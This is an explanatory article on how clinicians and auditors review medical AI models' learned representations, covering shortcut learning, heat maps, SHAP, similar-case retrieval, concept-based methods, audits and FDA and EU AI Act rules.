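# How clinicians and auditors review opaque learned representations in medical AI

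## What is a learned medical representation, and who has to review it?

A medical AI model takes data about a patient, such as a scan, a microscope slide or a health record, and outputs a prediction, for instance the probability that a lung has collapsed. Most current models are neural networks, which compute the prediction in a very large number of small arithmetic steps. Partway through, the network converts the input into a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers. This list is called the representation (or embedding) of the input, and the part of the model that produces it is called the encoder. The rest of the model computes the prediction from the representation alone, and no clinician can tell what the representation means by looking at its numbers.

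The representation is called "learned" because nobody wrote a rule for what its 300th number should measure. People are still responsible for the result. A radiologist signs the report, and a hospital decides whether to buy the software and keep using it. Researchers have therefore developed various explanation formats, which are ways of presenting information about a model's prediction or representation to people.

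### From pixels to a prediction

A patient suddenly becomes short of breath and gets a chest X-ray. The doctor wants to know whether the patient has a pneumothorax, a leak of air into the space between the lung and the chest wall that lets the lung collapse. A computer stores the X-ray as a grid of brightness values, about a million of them at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Each value has a plain meaning (how bright the image is at one spot) but is almost useless for diagnosis by itself.

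The encoder passes the grid through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the products and applies a simple further step, such as replacing negative results with zero. The last layer outputs the representation, z, which has perhaps 1,024 numbers. Training sets the weights by automatically adjusting them over many images to reduce a measure of error. It does not require any of the 1,024 numbers to match something a radiologist would name.

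The last step, a linear layer, is short enough to write down:

score = w·z + b = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₀₂₄z₁₀₂₄ + b

Here w is a list of 1,024 weights, one for each number in z, and b is a constant. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), then turns the score into a probability. A score of 0 gives 50%, and a score of 2 gives about 88%.

Because this last step is so small, a developer can leave the encoder unchanged and train only a new w and b for each new finding. A foundation model is a large encoder or language model that developers train on broad data and reuse in this way. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, tested two of them on CT and MRI images. BiomedParse, a biomedical model, turns each image into 1,536 numbers, and DINOv3, a general-purpose one, into 1,024. Classifiers that received only these numbers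 scored 0.907 and 0.912 at recognising anatomy, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Classifiers on an untrained copy of BiomedParse, with random weights, scored only 0.606 to 0.651 (after a recoding step that lowered the trained encoders' scores by 7 to 10%). So training does put anatomical information into the list of numbers, but nobody can tell by looking where in the list it is. Reuse also means that a flaw in a shared encoder can reach every task built on it.

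### Why a single number need not mean anything

Reviewing a representation one coordinate at a time, by asking what each stands for, can fail. For example, suppose z has two numbers, z = (5, 10), with weights w = (2, 1) and b = −18. The score is 10 + 10 − 18 = 2, and the two coordinates contribute equally.

Rotating z and w together by about 53 degrees changes the representation to (−5, 10) and the weights to (0.4, 2.2). The score is −2 + 22 − 18, which is still 2, so the patient gets the same 88%. But the first coordinate now counts slightly against a pneumothorax, and the second provides all the evidence for one.

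This is no accident of the numbers. A rotation is a matrix R for which RᵀR is the identity matrix, so for any representation

(Rw)·(Rz) = wᵀRᵀRz = w·z

and the same holds in 1,024 dimensions as in two. For any model of this kind there are infinitely many others whose predictions agree on every patient and whose coordinates all differ. No amount of accuracy testing could pick out one of them as having the true coordinates.

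The argument shows only that a coordinate need not mean anything. A single coordinate may still correspond to something a clinician could name if the encoder ends with a step that treats each coordinate separately, such as replacing negative values with zero, or if the training method favours particular axes. Someone has to check whether it does in a given model.

Rotating the representations and w together doesn't change the distances or angles between them. Two X-rays whose representations are close together stay close together, and the angle between w and each image's representation stays the same. Most methods that work on the representation therefore use neighbours or directions. Others try to find better axes. One example is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a representation as many features, only a few of which are active at once.

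### Shortcuts

An unreadable representation is more than a nuisance because a model can get good test results without having good grounds for its predictions. It may rely on a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease.

Doctors treat a large pneumothorax with a chest drain, a tube through the chest wall that lets the air out, and they usually take another X-ray to check its position. A hospital's archive can therefore hold many images labeled "pneumothorax" that already show a drain, while far fewer of the other images show one. A model trained on this archive can reduce its error substantially just by detecting drains.

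A respectable overall result can hide this problem. In a hypothetical test set of 100 images with a pneumothorax, 80 also show a drain. The model flags all 80 of those but only 5 of the other 20, so it finds 85% of all cases but only 25% of those without a drain. A warning would be most useful for the patients without a drain, including the breathless patient, because nobody has treated them yet.

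Nothing in z or w gives the problem away. The drain affects the representation just as the lungs and ribs do, and a list of weights that favours it looks like any other list of weights. (Even proof that z contains information about drains would not settle whether the prediction uses it.)

### The clinician and the auditor

Two kinds of people might catch this error, and they work under very different conditions.

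The clinician is making a decision about one patient and has a few minutes to work out whether to believe the model's output in this case. She has information that the model lacks, such as the physical examination and perhaps the patient's earlier X-rays. She usually cannot rerun the model on a changed image or look up how it performed on the last thousand patients. Sometimes she has no time to review anything. For that reason, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), treats urgent decisions separately.

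An audit is a planned search for errors in a model by someone who does not have to trust its developer, such as a hospital's own data team, a regulator or an outside research group. Auditors work without a patient waiting, and they have many cases with known outcomes and more access to the model than clinicians do. They can often run it on new inputs and can sometimes examine its weights.

Suppose an X-ray shows both a drain and a collapsed lung, and the model gives it a high score. The clinician sees a correct answer and has no reason to object. If someone has recorded which X-rays show drains, the auditor can quickly split the whole test set by whether a drain is present and compare the results for the two groups, 100% and 25%.

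Some interview evidence suggests that people in different roles also want different information. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians cared most about how to use and act on an output within their existing work, while the AI experts concentrated on technical characteristics and performance metrics. This is only suggestive, because the sample was small and from one country, and AI experts are not the same as auditors. Perhaps more relevant here, trust and accountability were largely delegated to institutions, yet clinicians reported limited legal and organisational support for dealing with errors. If that is common, clinicians are relying on someone else to have audited the model.

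### The formats, and two ways they can go wrong

The table lists the main explanation formats. Several use attribution, a score for how much each pixel, region or input variable contributed to a prediction. Others use concepts, which are properties that clinicians can name, such as fluid around the lung.

| Format | What it shows | One case or the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map | Attribution for each area of an image, as a colour overlay | One case |
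| Importance scores | Attribution for each input variable, such as age or a blood test | One case; averages describe the model |
| Similar cases | Earlier cases whose representations lie closest to this one | One case |
| Named concepts | How strongly a concept is present, or how far predictions depend on it | Either |
| Sparse features | Units of a sparse autoencoder, with the images that activate each most | The whole model; the active units describe one case |
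| Counterfactual image | A minimally altered version of the image that changes the prediction | One case |
| Written explanation | Reasons in ordinary language | One case |

The last column is a rough guide. An auditor can collect heat maps or counterfactual images for a thousand patients and search them for a pattern, which makes the collection evidence about the model. Using evidence about the model to explain one patient's score is harder. A clinician who knows that a model generally depends on drains still doesn't know whether the drain determined today's score.

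Any of these formats can be judged by its faithfulness, which is how accurately it describes what the model computes, or by its plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to a person. An explanation can have either one without the other. If the pneumothorax model depends on the drain but its heat map highlights the edge of the collapsed lung, the map is plausible but unfaithful, and it will reassure a radiologist who ought to be worried. A heat map that highlights the drain looks wrong to the same radiologist, but it is faithful, and it is more useful because it exposes the fault. A survey in which clinicians say they like an explanation measures its plausibility, so faithfulness has to be tested separately on the model.

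A second pair of terms describes how the clinician responds to the advice. Overreliance is following AI advice when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Suppose the advice is right in 90 cases out of 100. A clinician who always follows it shows no underreliance, but she gets the other ten cases wrong. Her overall accuracy may well be higher than it was without the model, so a reviewer could not tell from accuracy alone that she has stopped checking the advice. Regulators call the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions automation bias. The FDA uses the term for two kinds of error, acting on incorrect advice and failing to act because no prompt came.

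### What the law requires

Both US and EU law require some of this to be open to review, though neither requires a representation that a person can read. In the United States, decision-support software avoids regulation as a medical device only if it meets four statutory criteria. The fourth is that the software must be intended to let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them. For this, the FDA's non-binding guidance of 29 January 2026 recommends a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm and on what data, together with relevant facts about the patient, including any missing inputs. Software for time-critical decisions does not meet this criterion. Software that analyses medical images fails the first criterion, so an X-ray model remains a device however well its developer explains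 it. In the EU, the AI Act's duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI in medical devices that need third-party assessment. In the European Commission's consolidated text, *Article 13* requires enough transparency for deployers, such as hospitals, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee a system be able to interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the system. As of December 2026, neither article yet applies to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. It exempts systems already on the market by then unless their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. It also instructs the Commission to specify, by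 2 August 2027, where existing product law gives equal protection and the AI Act's duties may be reduced. The duties that apply to hospitals in 2028 may therefore be narrower than those in the present text of the two articles.

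## What do heat maps, importance scores and similar cases show about one prediction?

The breathless patient's doctor wants to know what the model based its 88% probability of pneumothorax on. Heat maps direct her to places in the image, importance scores to measurements in the record, and similar cases to earlier patients. Each leaves out some information, and it helps to know which calculation removes it.

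### Grad-CAM

Most heat maps in the studies below come from Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping). Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed it for convolutional networks, which keep a rough spatial layout until late in the encoder. The last convolutional layer outputs a stack of small grids called feature maps. In two of the networks they used, each grid had 14 by 14 positions.

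Grad-CAM takes one image and one finding. For every position in every feature map, it first calculates how fast the finding's score would rise if the value there rose slightly. This rate is the gradient. It then averages the gradients over each feature map to get one weight per map:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

Here y is the score, Aᵏᵢⱼ is the value of feature map k at row i and column j, and Z is the number of positions. Finally it multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results together, and replaces negative totals with zero (the ReLU function):

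L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Software stretches L to the size of the X-ray and lays it over the image as colours.

Many X-ray models average each feature map to get one number of z and then apply the linear layer. In that design αₖ is simply wₖ, apart from a constant factor, and the score becomes

score = b + (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ (Σₖ wₖAᵏᵢⱼ)

The expression in brackets is the heat map before negative values are removed. The map therefore spreads the score over the image, and a rotation that mixes the coordinates of z does not change the map. This is an advantage over reading coordinates one by one. But Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, conclude from the same algebra that the map is not independent evidence about the decision. A strong map beside a high score does not give a doctor separate confirmation of the score, because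 both come from the same calculation.

Grad-CAM shows where the model responded but not what it responded to, because the sum over k combines all the feature maps into one value per position. Suppose one feature map responds to tubes and has weight 2, and another responds to lung edges and has weight 1. A position where their values are 3 and 0 gets 2×3 + 1×0 = 6. A position where their values are 0 and 6 also gets 6, so the two have the same colour. Doctors place the chest drain in the space where the air has collected, so a red patch there fits both a model that detects collapsed lungs and a model that detects drains. The coarse grid also makes the location imprecise, since each of the 14 by 14 positions covers a square about 73 pixels wide on a 1,024-pixel X-ray. The ReLU then removes whatever counted against the finding.

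Heat maps of microscope slides usually show attention weights instead. A slide is too large to process at once, so the model cuts it into thousands of patches, encodes each one, and averages the representations using a learned attention weight for each patch. Developers then colour the slide by these weights, as *FOCUS* (2026) does for a foundation model that reads brain and spinal cord tissue during surgery. *GCE-MIL* (2026) objects that training optimises attention weights only for classification accuracy, which doesn't ensure that they are good evidence. Attention weights also have no sign, so they don't show whether a patch pushed the model towards its prediction or away from it.

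### Shapley values

The inputs in a health record have names, so an explanation can score how much each one contributed to a prediction instead of colouring regions of an image. Lundberg and Lee's SHAP method calculates these scores using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff fairly among players.

A model might estimate a patient's risk of sepsis from age and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. Suppose it estimates the risk as 0.10 with neither input known, 0.30 with lactate alone, 0.20 with age alone and 0.60 with both. Lactate's share of the rise from 0.10 to 0.60 depends on which input is added first. If lactate is added first, it contributes 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. If it is added after age, it contributes 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40. Lactate's Shapley value is the average over the two orders, 0.30. Age contributes 0.10 if added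 first and 0.30 if added second, so its Shapley value is 0.20. The two values add up to the full rise of 0.50.

For n inputs the formula is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out input i, and v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S are known. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

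In the example, the separate effects of lactate and age are 0.20 and 0.10, which add up to 0.30. The other 0.20 of the rise appears only when both inputs are known. SHAP splits this interaction equally between the two inputs, so it can't be seen in the final values. A second model with risks of 0.10 with neither input known, 0.40 with lactate alone, 0.30 with age alone and 0.60 with both has no interaction, but its Shapley values are also 0.30 and 0.20.

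The difference can matter at the bedside. Suppose the laboratory calls to say that the lactate sample was spoiled. The doctor might subtract lactate's 0.30 from 0.60 and conclude that the risk is 0.30. For the second model she is right. For the first the correct figure is 0.20, the risk with age alone. (Extended versions of SHAP report interactions separately, but the usual bar chart does not.)

"Not known" also needs a definition, because most models can't run with an input missing. SHAP replaces the missing input with values from a background set of other cases, and a different background gives different scores. Da Silva (2026), in *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, used 200 tumour-free images as the background. The resulting SHAP maps varied more between similar-looking images than the other methods' maps did.

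Another difficulty is that the number of sets S doubles with each extra input. Twenty inputs already have about a million sets, so SHAP has to approximate for images. Applying SHAP to z instead would explain little, because every rotation would change how SHAP divides the prediction among the coordinates.

### Similar cases and prototypes

Distances between representations survive rotation, which makes them a sounder basis for review than coordinates. To retrieve similar cases, the software computes z for the new X-ray, measures its distance to the stored representation of every X-ray in an archive, and displays the nearest few with their confirmed diagnoses. The usual distance is

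d(z, z′) = √[(z₁ − z′₁)² + … + (z₁₀₂₄ − z′₁₀₂₄)²]

This is a nearest-neighbour search. (Some displays of example cases work differently: Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, retrieved images by the predicted diagnosis, not by distance.)

The distance formula counts differences in all directions equally, but the prediction depends only on the direction of w. Two images can therefore be close for reasons unrelated to the disease. Suppose z has two numbers, where the first determines the pneumothorax score and the second reflects the patient's build. The new X-ray is at (3, 10). An archived X-ray with the same pneumothorax evidence but a different build is at (3, 0), a distance of 10. The search instead returns an X-ray at (0, 9), which shows no sign of pneumothorax but is only about 3.2 away because the patient's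 build is similar.

Real representations hold such information. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) trained two networks to detect fluid around the lung, using equal numbers of men and women with and without it. A simple classifier could still predict the patient's sex from the representations, with scores of 0.909 and 0.758 on the scale where 0.5 is guessing. They did not test retrieval, but a search in these representations could easily favour patients of the same sex. Measuring distance only along w would remove this problem, but it would also defeat most of the purpose of the search, which would return any X-rays with the same score, however different they looked.

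One advantage of similar cases over a heat map is that a doctor can notice what the cases have in common. If the five X-rays closest to the patient's all contain a chest drain, she can see the drains and may wonder whether the model is using them. She still can't tell whether the drains affected the score or only which X-rays counted as similar. A cue that people cannot see, such as the noise pattern of one scanner, will go unnoticed with either method.

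Prototypes are typical cases that a model learns during training. A prototype network compares its representation of each part of an image with a set of stored vectors, each tied to a patch from a real training image, and predicts from a weighted sum of the similarities. Because the prediction is computed from these comparisons, they are a more faithful explanation than neighbours that software looks up afterwards. The similarity is still a distance between lists of numbers that people can't interpret, so, as with neighbours, a patch can match a prototype for an irrelevant reason. As da Silva notes, the best-known design, ProtoPNet, also requires developers to change and retrain the model, which is awkward for a product that already has approval.

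Other developers add prototypes to an existing encoder. *FOCUS* builds a dictionary of prototypes from one set of slides and then uses separate slides to check whether each prototype is more common in tumours with a particular molecular change. This separation matters because, with enough prototypes, some will match any label by chance.

### Does the map depend on the model?

A heat map of a chest X-ray can look sensible just because it traces the heart and ribs. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for this by replacing the model's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputing the maps at each stage. A map that stays the same cannot depend on what the model learned.

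When the model's weights were randomised, plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which draw sharper pictures, hardly changed even when every weight was random. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter with no trained model. Integrated Gradients, which sums gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, was harder to judge. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several layers were randomised, but the map no longer matched the original in which pixels counted for the prediction and which counted against it. In a second test, the researchers trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted the handwritten digit in a way that a viewer might accept.

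The test images were photographs, digits and clothing, and the result depends partly on that choice. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the weight test with images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation then highlighted the right object and passed. If an image has only one object, a good map and an edge detector will probably both highlight it, so similarity to an edge detector is weaker evidence against a map than it first appears.

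*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls randomisation checks necessary but not sufficient. When Chapagai and colleagues randomised only the final layer of two chest X-ray models, the correlation between the new Grad-CAM maps and the old ones fell to 0.03 and −0.13. The maps clearly depended on what the models had learned, but they were still almost useless for spotting errors.

### Does the map agree with a radiologist?

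The obvious way to test a medical heat map is to compare it with an expert's outline. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, had radiologists outline ten findings on chest X-rays. A separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings, to measure how well radiologists agree. The researchers compared seven heat-map methods with the first set of outlines, using two measures, overlap and hit rate. Overlap is the area that the map and the outline share, divided by the total area they cover. The hit rate is the share of maps whose hottest point falls inside the outline.

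Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven, but its overlap was still about a quarter lower than the second group's on average, and its hit rate was 29% lower. It did worst on small, scattered or irregularly shaped findings, and for lung lesions its overlap was 76% below the radiologists'. But for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, its overlap was 56% higher than theirs.

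The drain is a support device, a category that covers tubes and wires. The model recognised these devices almost perfectly, with a score of 0.969, but the hottest point of the map was on the device only 36% of the time. A map that misses the drain is therefore weak evidence that the model did not use it.

Heat maps from newer models still locate findings less accurately than radiologists do. On 520 findings from the same hospital's X-rays, Chapagai and colleagues measured a Grad-CAM hit rate of 0.575 for a convolutional network and 0.381 for a vision transformer, a newer type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, compared with 0.888 for radiologists. Another option is to build the map into the model. *MedicalPatchNet* computes its predictions from separate patches of the X-ray and is almost as accurate as a standard network, scoring 0.907 against 0.908 on ten findings.

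The gap measures how plausible the maps are, so even a faithful map would score badly if the model relied on drains. Saporta and colleagues therefore say they can't tell whether a bad map comes from the method or the model. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) describes the opposite risk, that a plausible map may be unfaithful. In a widely used set of brain scans, the type of tumour can be predicted from parts of the image outside the tumour. A model trained on these scans may use both the tumour and those other parts, and a heat map that highlights only the tumour would then leave out some of what the model used.

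### Does the map show what changes the prediction?

The simplest test of a heat map's faithfulness is to cover one small square of the image, run the model again, record how much the score changes, and repeat for every square. The recorded changes form a second map, which researchers can correlate with the heat map.

*Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) did this on a 16 by 16 grid for 984 findings. One heat map method agreed better with radiologists' boxes under a loose standard of overlap but agreed less with the covering test on all three networks, so choosing a method by that overlap would have meant picking the less faithful one.

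*Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) applied the test to vision-language models, which take an image and a question and write an answer. Developers often present these models' attention weights as heat maps. For MedGemma, a medical model, and Qwen3-VL, a general one, the correlations between attention and the covering test ranged from −0.05 to −0.17, so the squares with the most attention tended to matter slightly less than the others. On a second set of X-rays, MedGemma's correlations were around +0.06. Together, these results suggest that the two maps are close to unrelated. LLaVA-RAD, a radiology model, had a positive correlation of 0.14, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so there was very little for its heat map to explain.

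This failure apparently does not extend entirely to ordinary X-ray classifiers. In the same study, Grad-CAM maps from two classifiers matched radiologists' outlines better than shuffled maps did. For one of the classifiers, the researchers also revealed an image piece by piece. The prediction recovered slightly faster when they revealed the highest-ranked pixels first than when they revealed pixels in random order (0.690 against 0.666).

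The covering test can also mislead, because a partly covered image is unlike any the model was trained on. A black square on a chest X-ray could even resemble air. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, warns that replacing pixels with a fixed value can distort the result. For vision transformers, it recommends blocking the model's attention to a patch instead, which it notes medical researchers rarely do. Sadanandan and Behzadan used grey squares, but they also tried other fillings, and none made the correlations positive.

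### Can a bad map warn of a wrong prediction?

This matters to a doctor mainly if an odd-looking map is a reason to distrust the score. Chapagai and colleagues ran the largest direct test of this in November 2026. They trained the two networks on X-rays from one American hospital and examined 303,768 decisions per model across that hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings that the models flagged were not there, depending on the model and site.

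The researchers reduced each map to one number, the share of attribution that fell on the chest divided by the share of the image that the chest occupies. A value of 1 means the map is no more concentrated on the chest than a uniform map would be. They then tested how well this number separated correct flags from wrong ones. For the convolutional network, it scored 0.484 at the training hospital and 0.487 at Stanford, no better than guessing, and 0.618 in Hanoi. A much simpler signal, the distance between the model's score and its decision threshold, did better at every site. Combining the two, with settings fixed at the training hospital, improved error detection by at most 0.011 and made it worse in Hanoi. Flags with more concentrated maps were more often correct in Hanoi but slightly more often wrong at the training hospital.

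In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's flags were wrong. Keeping only the half of the flags with the highest scores relative to the threshold reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half whose heat maps were most centred on the chest reduced it only to 50.3%.

This is strong evidence against using the position of a heat map as an automatic alarm, but weaker evidence against having a radiologist look at the map. The measure counts any attribution on the chest as plausible, even on the wrong lung or on a chest drain, and a radiologist could notice both. Experiments with radiologists are needed to test whether they do notice, and whether that improves their decisions.

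### When methods disagree

A doctor who doubts one map might ask for another kind. da Silva compared five methods on three networks that look for breast cancer cells in small images of lymph nodes. Two of the methods were versions of LIME, which hides random parts of an image many times and fits a simple linear model to the changes in the prediction. One version divides the image into regular squares, and the other averages the results of three ways of dividing it along the tissue's contours. Another method, Grad-CAM++, refines Grad-CAM by weighting each position separately.

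| Method | Overlap with pathologists' outlines (best network) | Average fall in probability as the top-ranked pixels disappear | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| LIME, averaged | 0.49 | 0.53 | 31.7 |
| SHAP | 0.46 | 0.61 | 14.2 |
| LIME, squares | 0.44 | 0.49 | 8.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.04 |

Grad-CAM++ agreed most closely with pathologists, and SHAP was the most faithful by this test, so the better method depends on whether agreement or faithfulness matters more. Speed also matters, because one slide can contain 10,000 such images, and SHAP would need about 39 hours to process them.

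The study also measured how far the methods agreed with each other, using the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. It ranged from 0.52 to 0.71 between pairs of methods. The paper treats the upper end as convergence and proposes showing pathologists the regions that at least two methods highlight. That interpretation seems generous, because a Dice coefficient of 0.71 means that two maps share roughly 55% of the area they jointly cover, and 0.52 means about 35%. Agreement also doesn't prove that a region matters, since methods can share a bias. In chest X-rays, agreement also depends on the network. Chapagai and colleagues found that for the convolutional network, Grad-CAM and SHAP largely agreed and LIME differed, while for the transformer, LIME and SHAP agreed and Grad-CAM differed.

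da Silva also reports a correlation of 0.81 between a network's accuracy and its maps' overlap with pathologists, and suggests that better models produce better explanations. With only three networks, this is thin evidence. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026), which includes chest X-rays with a pneumothorax, reaches the opposite conclusion about larger models, as its title announces. There is a bigger limitation for anyone hoping to catch mistakes: the pathology study measured overlap only on images that the networks had classified correctly.

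### Many maps at once

The best defence of attributions is that they are more useful across many patients than for one. Suppose a pneumothorax model relies on drains, and its maps peak on the drain only about 36% of the time, as the device maps did for Saporta and colleagues. A doctor with one map will usually see nothing odd, but an auditor with 300 maps will see the peak on a drain more than 100 times and is unlikely to put that down to chance. Random errors in single maps tend to cancel out over many cases, though an error that a method makes every time does not.

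The method OSCAR, from Achara and colleagues, turns this idea into a statistical test. It needs a suspected shortcut, such as the patient's sex, and compares three models: the one under audit, one trained to recognise sex, and a reference model trained for the same diagnosis on data balanced by sex. For each model, OSCAR divides every image's heat map into regions, ranks the regions by average attribution, and takes the median rank of each region over the whole test set. It then removes from the first two rankings whatever the reference model's ranking can predict, and correlates what is left:

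ρ = corr(e_audited, e_sex)

where e is the remainder for each model. A high value means that the audited model departs from the reference in the same regions that a sex classifier uses.

To test it, the researchers built a training set in which sex was a shortcut for detecting fluid around the lung. It had 4,975 women with fluid and 4,975 men without it, but only 25 women without fluid and 25 men with it. The correlation was 0.90 to 0.92 for one type of network and 0.76 to 0.80 for another. In a similar experiment on Alzheimer's disease in brain MRI, it was 0.89. As the researchers added more of the rare combinations to the chest training set, the correlation fell towards zero. In the first type of network, sex could be read from the representation almost equally well in the most biased model (a score of 0.924) and the balanced one (0.909), so this score could not show that the biased model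 relied on sex far more.

An auditor who has recorded each patient's sex could find the fault more easily by splitting the test set into groups. The first biased chest model was right only about 26% of the time in its worst group. OSCAR also shows where in the image the shortcut lies, but the value of this depends on whether the shortcut is confined to particular regions. In photographs of faces, with a planted shortcut linking hair colour to gender, turning down the implicated regions raised accuracy in the worst group from 21% to 75%. Doing the same on chest X-rays raised it from 26% to 30% for one network and lowered it slightly for the other. The researchers suggest that the cue for sex may be partly the shadow of breast tissue, which covers much of the image.

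OSCAR also assumes that the images line up. It requires an auditor to train two extra models, which a hospital that buys a finished product may not be able to do. It can't test for a shortcut that nobody has thought of, but Achara and colleagues point to earlier work that found recurring shortcuts by clustering heat maps, without a list of what to look for.

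## Does a model use the concepts that clinicians use?

A doctor looking at a heat map has to guess what the model detected. Concept methods start from a list of properties that people care about, such as a visible lung edge, and measure whether the prediction depends on them. The list can include suspected shortcuts, so an auditor can test directly whether the prediction depends on a chest drain.

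### A direction for each concept

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which works on a trained model without retraining it. To test for drains, an auditor collects X-rays that show a drain and others that don't, and runs the model on both sets to get their representations. The auditor then trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups of representations. The concept activation vector, v, is the direction perpendicular to the boundary between them, scaled to length 1. Moving a representation along v makes it more like those of X-rays with drains.

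The auditor then calculates how fast the score changes along that direction:

S(x) = lim_{ε→0} [h(z + εv) − h(z)] / ε = ∇h(z)·v

Here h is the part of the model that turns z into a score, and ∇h is its gradient. If h is a single linear layer, the gradient is w and S is w·v. With weights w = (2, 1) and a drain direction v = (0.6, 0.8), S is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. Moving one unit along v would raise a score of 0 to 2, and the probability from 50% to 88%. Like the score, S doesn't change under a rotation.

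The TCAV score summarises this over all images of one class:

TCAV score = (images in the class with S > 0) / (all images in the class)

A score of 0.9 for drains means moving towards "drain" would raise the pneumothorax score in 90% of the pneumothorax X-rays. The formula ignores the size of S, so a concept that raises every score slightly gets the same 1.0 as one that determines the result in every case. Just before a final linear layer, S is the same for all patients, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. Earlier layers are more informative because the gradient there varies between images.

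Any two groups of images will produce a direction, even groups picked at random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random comparison images, and discard a concept unless its scores differ significantly from 0.5. This doesn't separate concepts that usually appear together. If nearly every X-ray with a drain also shows a collapsed lung, v will partly point towards collapsed lungs. Comparing X-rays of collapsed lungs with and without drains should give a direction more specific to drains.

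In a test on photographs with printed captions, the TCAV scores closely matched whether a network relied on the picture or the caption. Fifty online workers who saw heat maps for the same task correctly judged which mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

Kim and colleagues also tried TCAV on a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For grade 4, the TCAV scores were high for the signs that doctors use and low for an irrelevant one. For grade 1, the scores were also fairly high for aneurysms that doctors associate with a higher grade. These scores plausibly explain why the model often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The consulting doctor said she would like to tell the model to give those aneurysms less weight, but TCAV offers no way to do that.

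### Models that predict concepts first

A concept bottleneck model does allow such corrections. It first predicts a score for each named concept and then computes the diagnosis from those scores alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built one to grade arthritis in knee X-rays using ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Its average grading error, on a severity scale from 0 to 3, was 0.42 to 0.44 depending on the training method, against 0.44 for a standard network, so the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. Reading the same concepts out of the standard network after training was less accurate, with an error of 0.68 against about 0.53 for the bottleneck model.

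Suppose a pneumothorax model uses two concepts, a visible lung edge (q₁) and missing lung markings beyond that edge (q₂):

score = 4q₁ + 2q₂ − 3

The model predicts q₁ = 0.9 and q₂ = 0.7 for the breathless patient, so the score is 3.6 + 1.4 − 3 = 2 and the probability is 88%. The doctor looks at the X-ray and sees that the supposed lung edge is a fold of skin, so she sets q₁ to 0. This lowers the score to −1.6 and the probability to 17%. In general, correcting a concept from q to its true value c changes the score by (c − q)w, which here is (0 − 0.9) × 4 = −3.6.

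Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing the predicted concept values with the recorded ones. Correcting two concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. No clinician took part, and a clinician would sometimes make a wrong correction. One version of the model, trained mostly to predict severity and very little to predict the concepts, got slightly worse when they corrected its concept values.

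Correcting one concept accurately can still make the prediction worse if its error was offsetting another. Suppose another patient does have a pneumothorax, with a visible lung edge but some markings beyond it, so the true values are 1 and 0. The model predicts 0.4 and 0.9, which gives a 60% probability of pneumothorax. If the doctor corrects only the second concept, the probability drops to 20%. Correcting both raises it to 73%.

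Developers can train models to avoid this, but the result needs careful checking. Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, studied corrections on three sets of breast ultrasound images, where the concepts were standard descriptors such as the margin of a lump. They separated the harm from corrections (the average rise in the model's loss, a measure of error) from the gain (the average fall):

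loss after correction = loss before + harm − gain

Training against the worst possible correction reduced the harm, but it reduced the gain by more in all 21 comparisons with training on the average correction. The models had mostly learned to respond less to corrections. A model that did not respond to corrections would cause no harm by this measure, so a buyer who compares products on harm alone may well choose the less helpful one.

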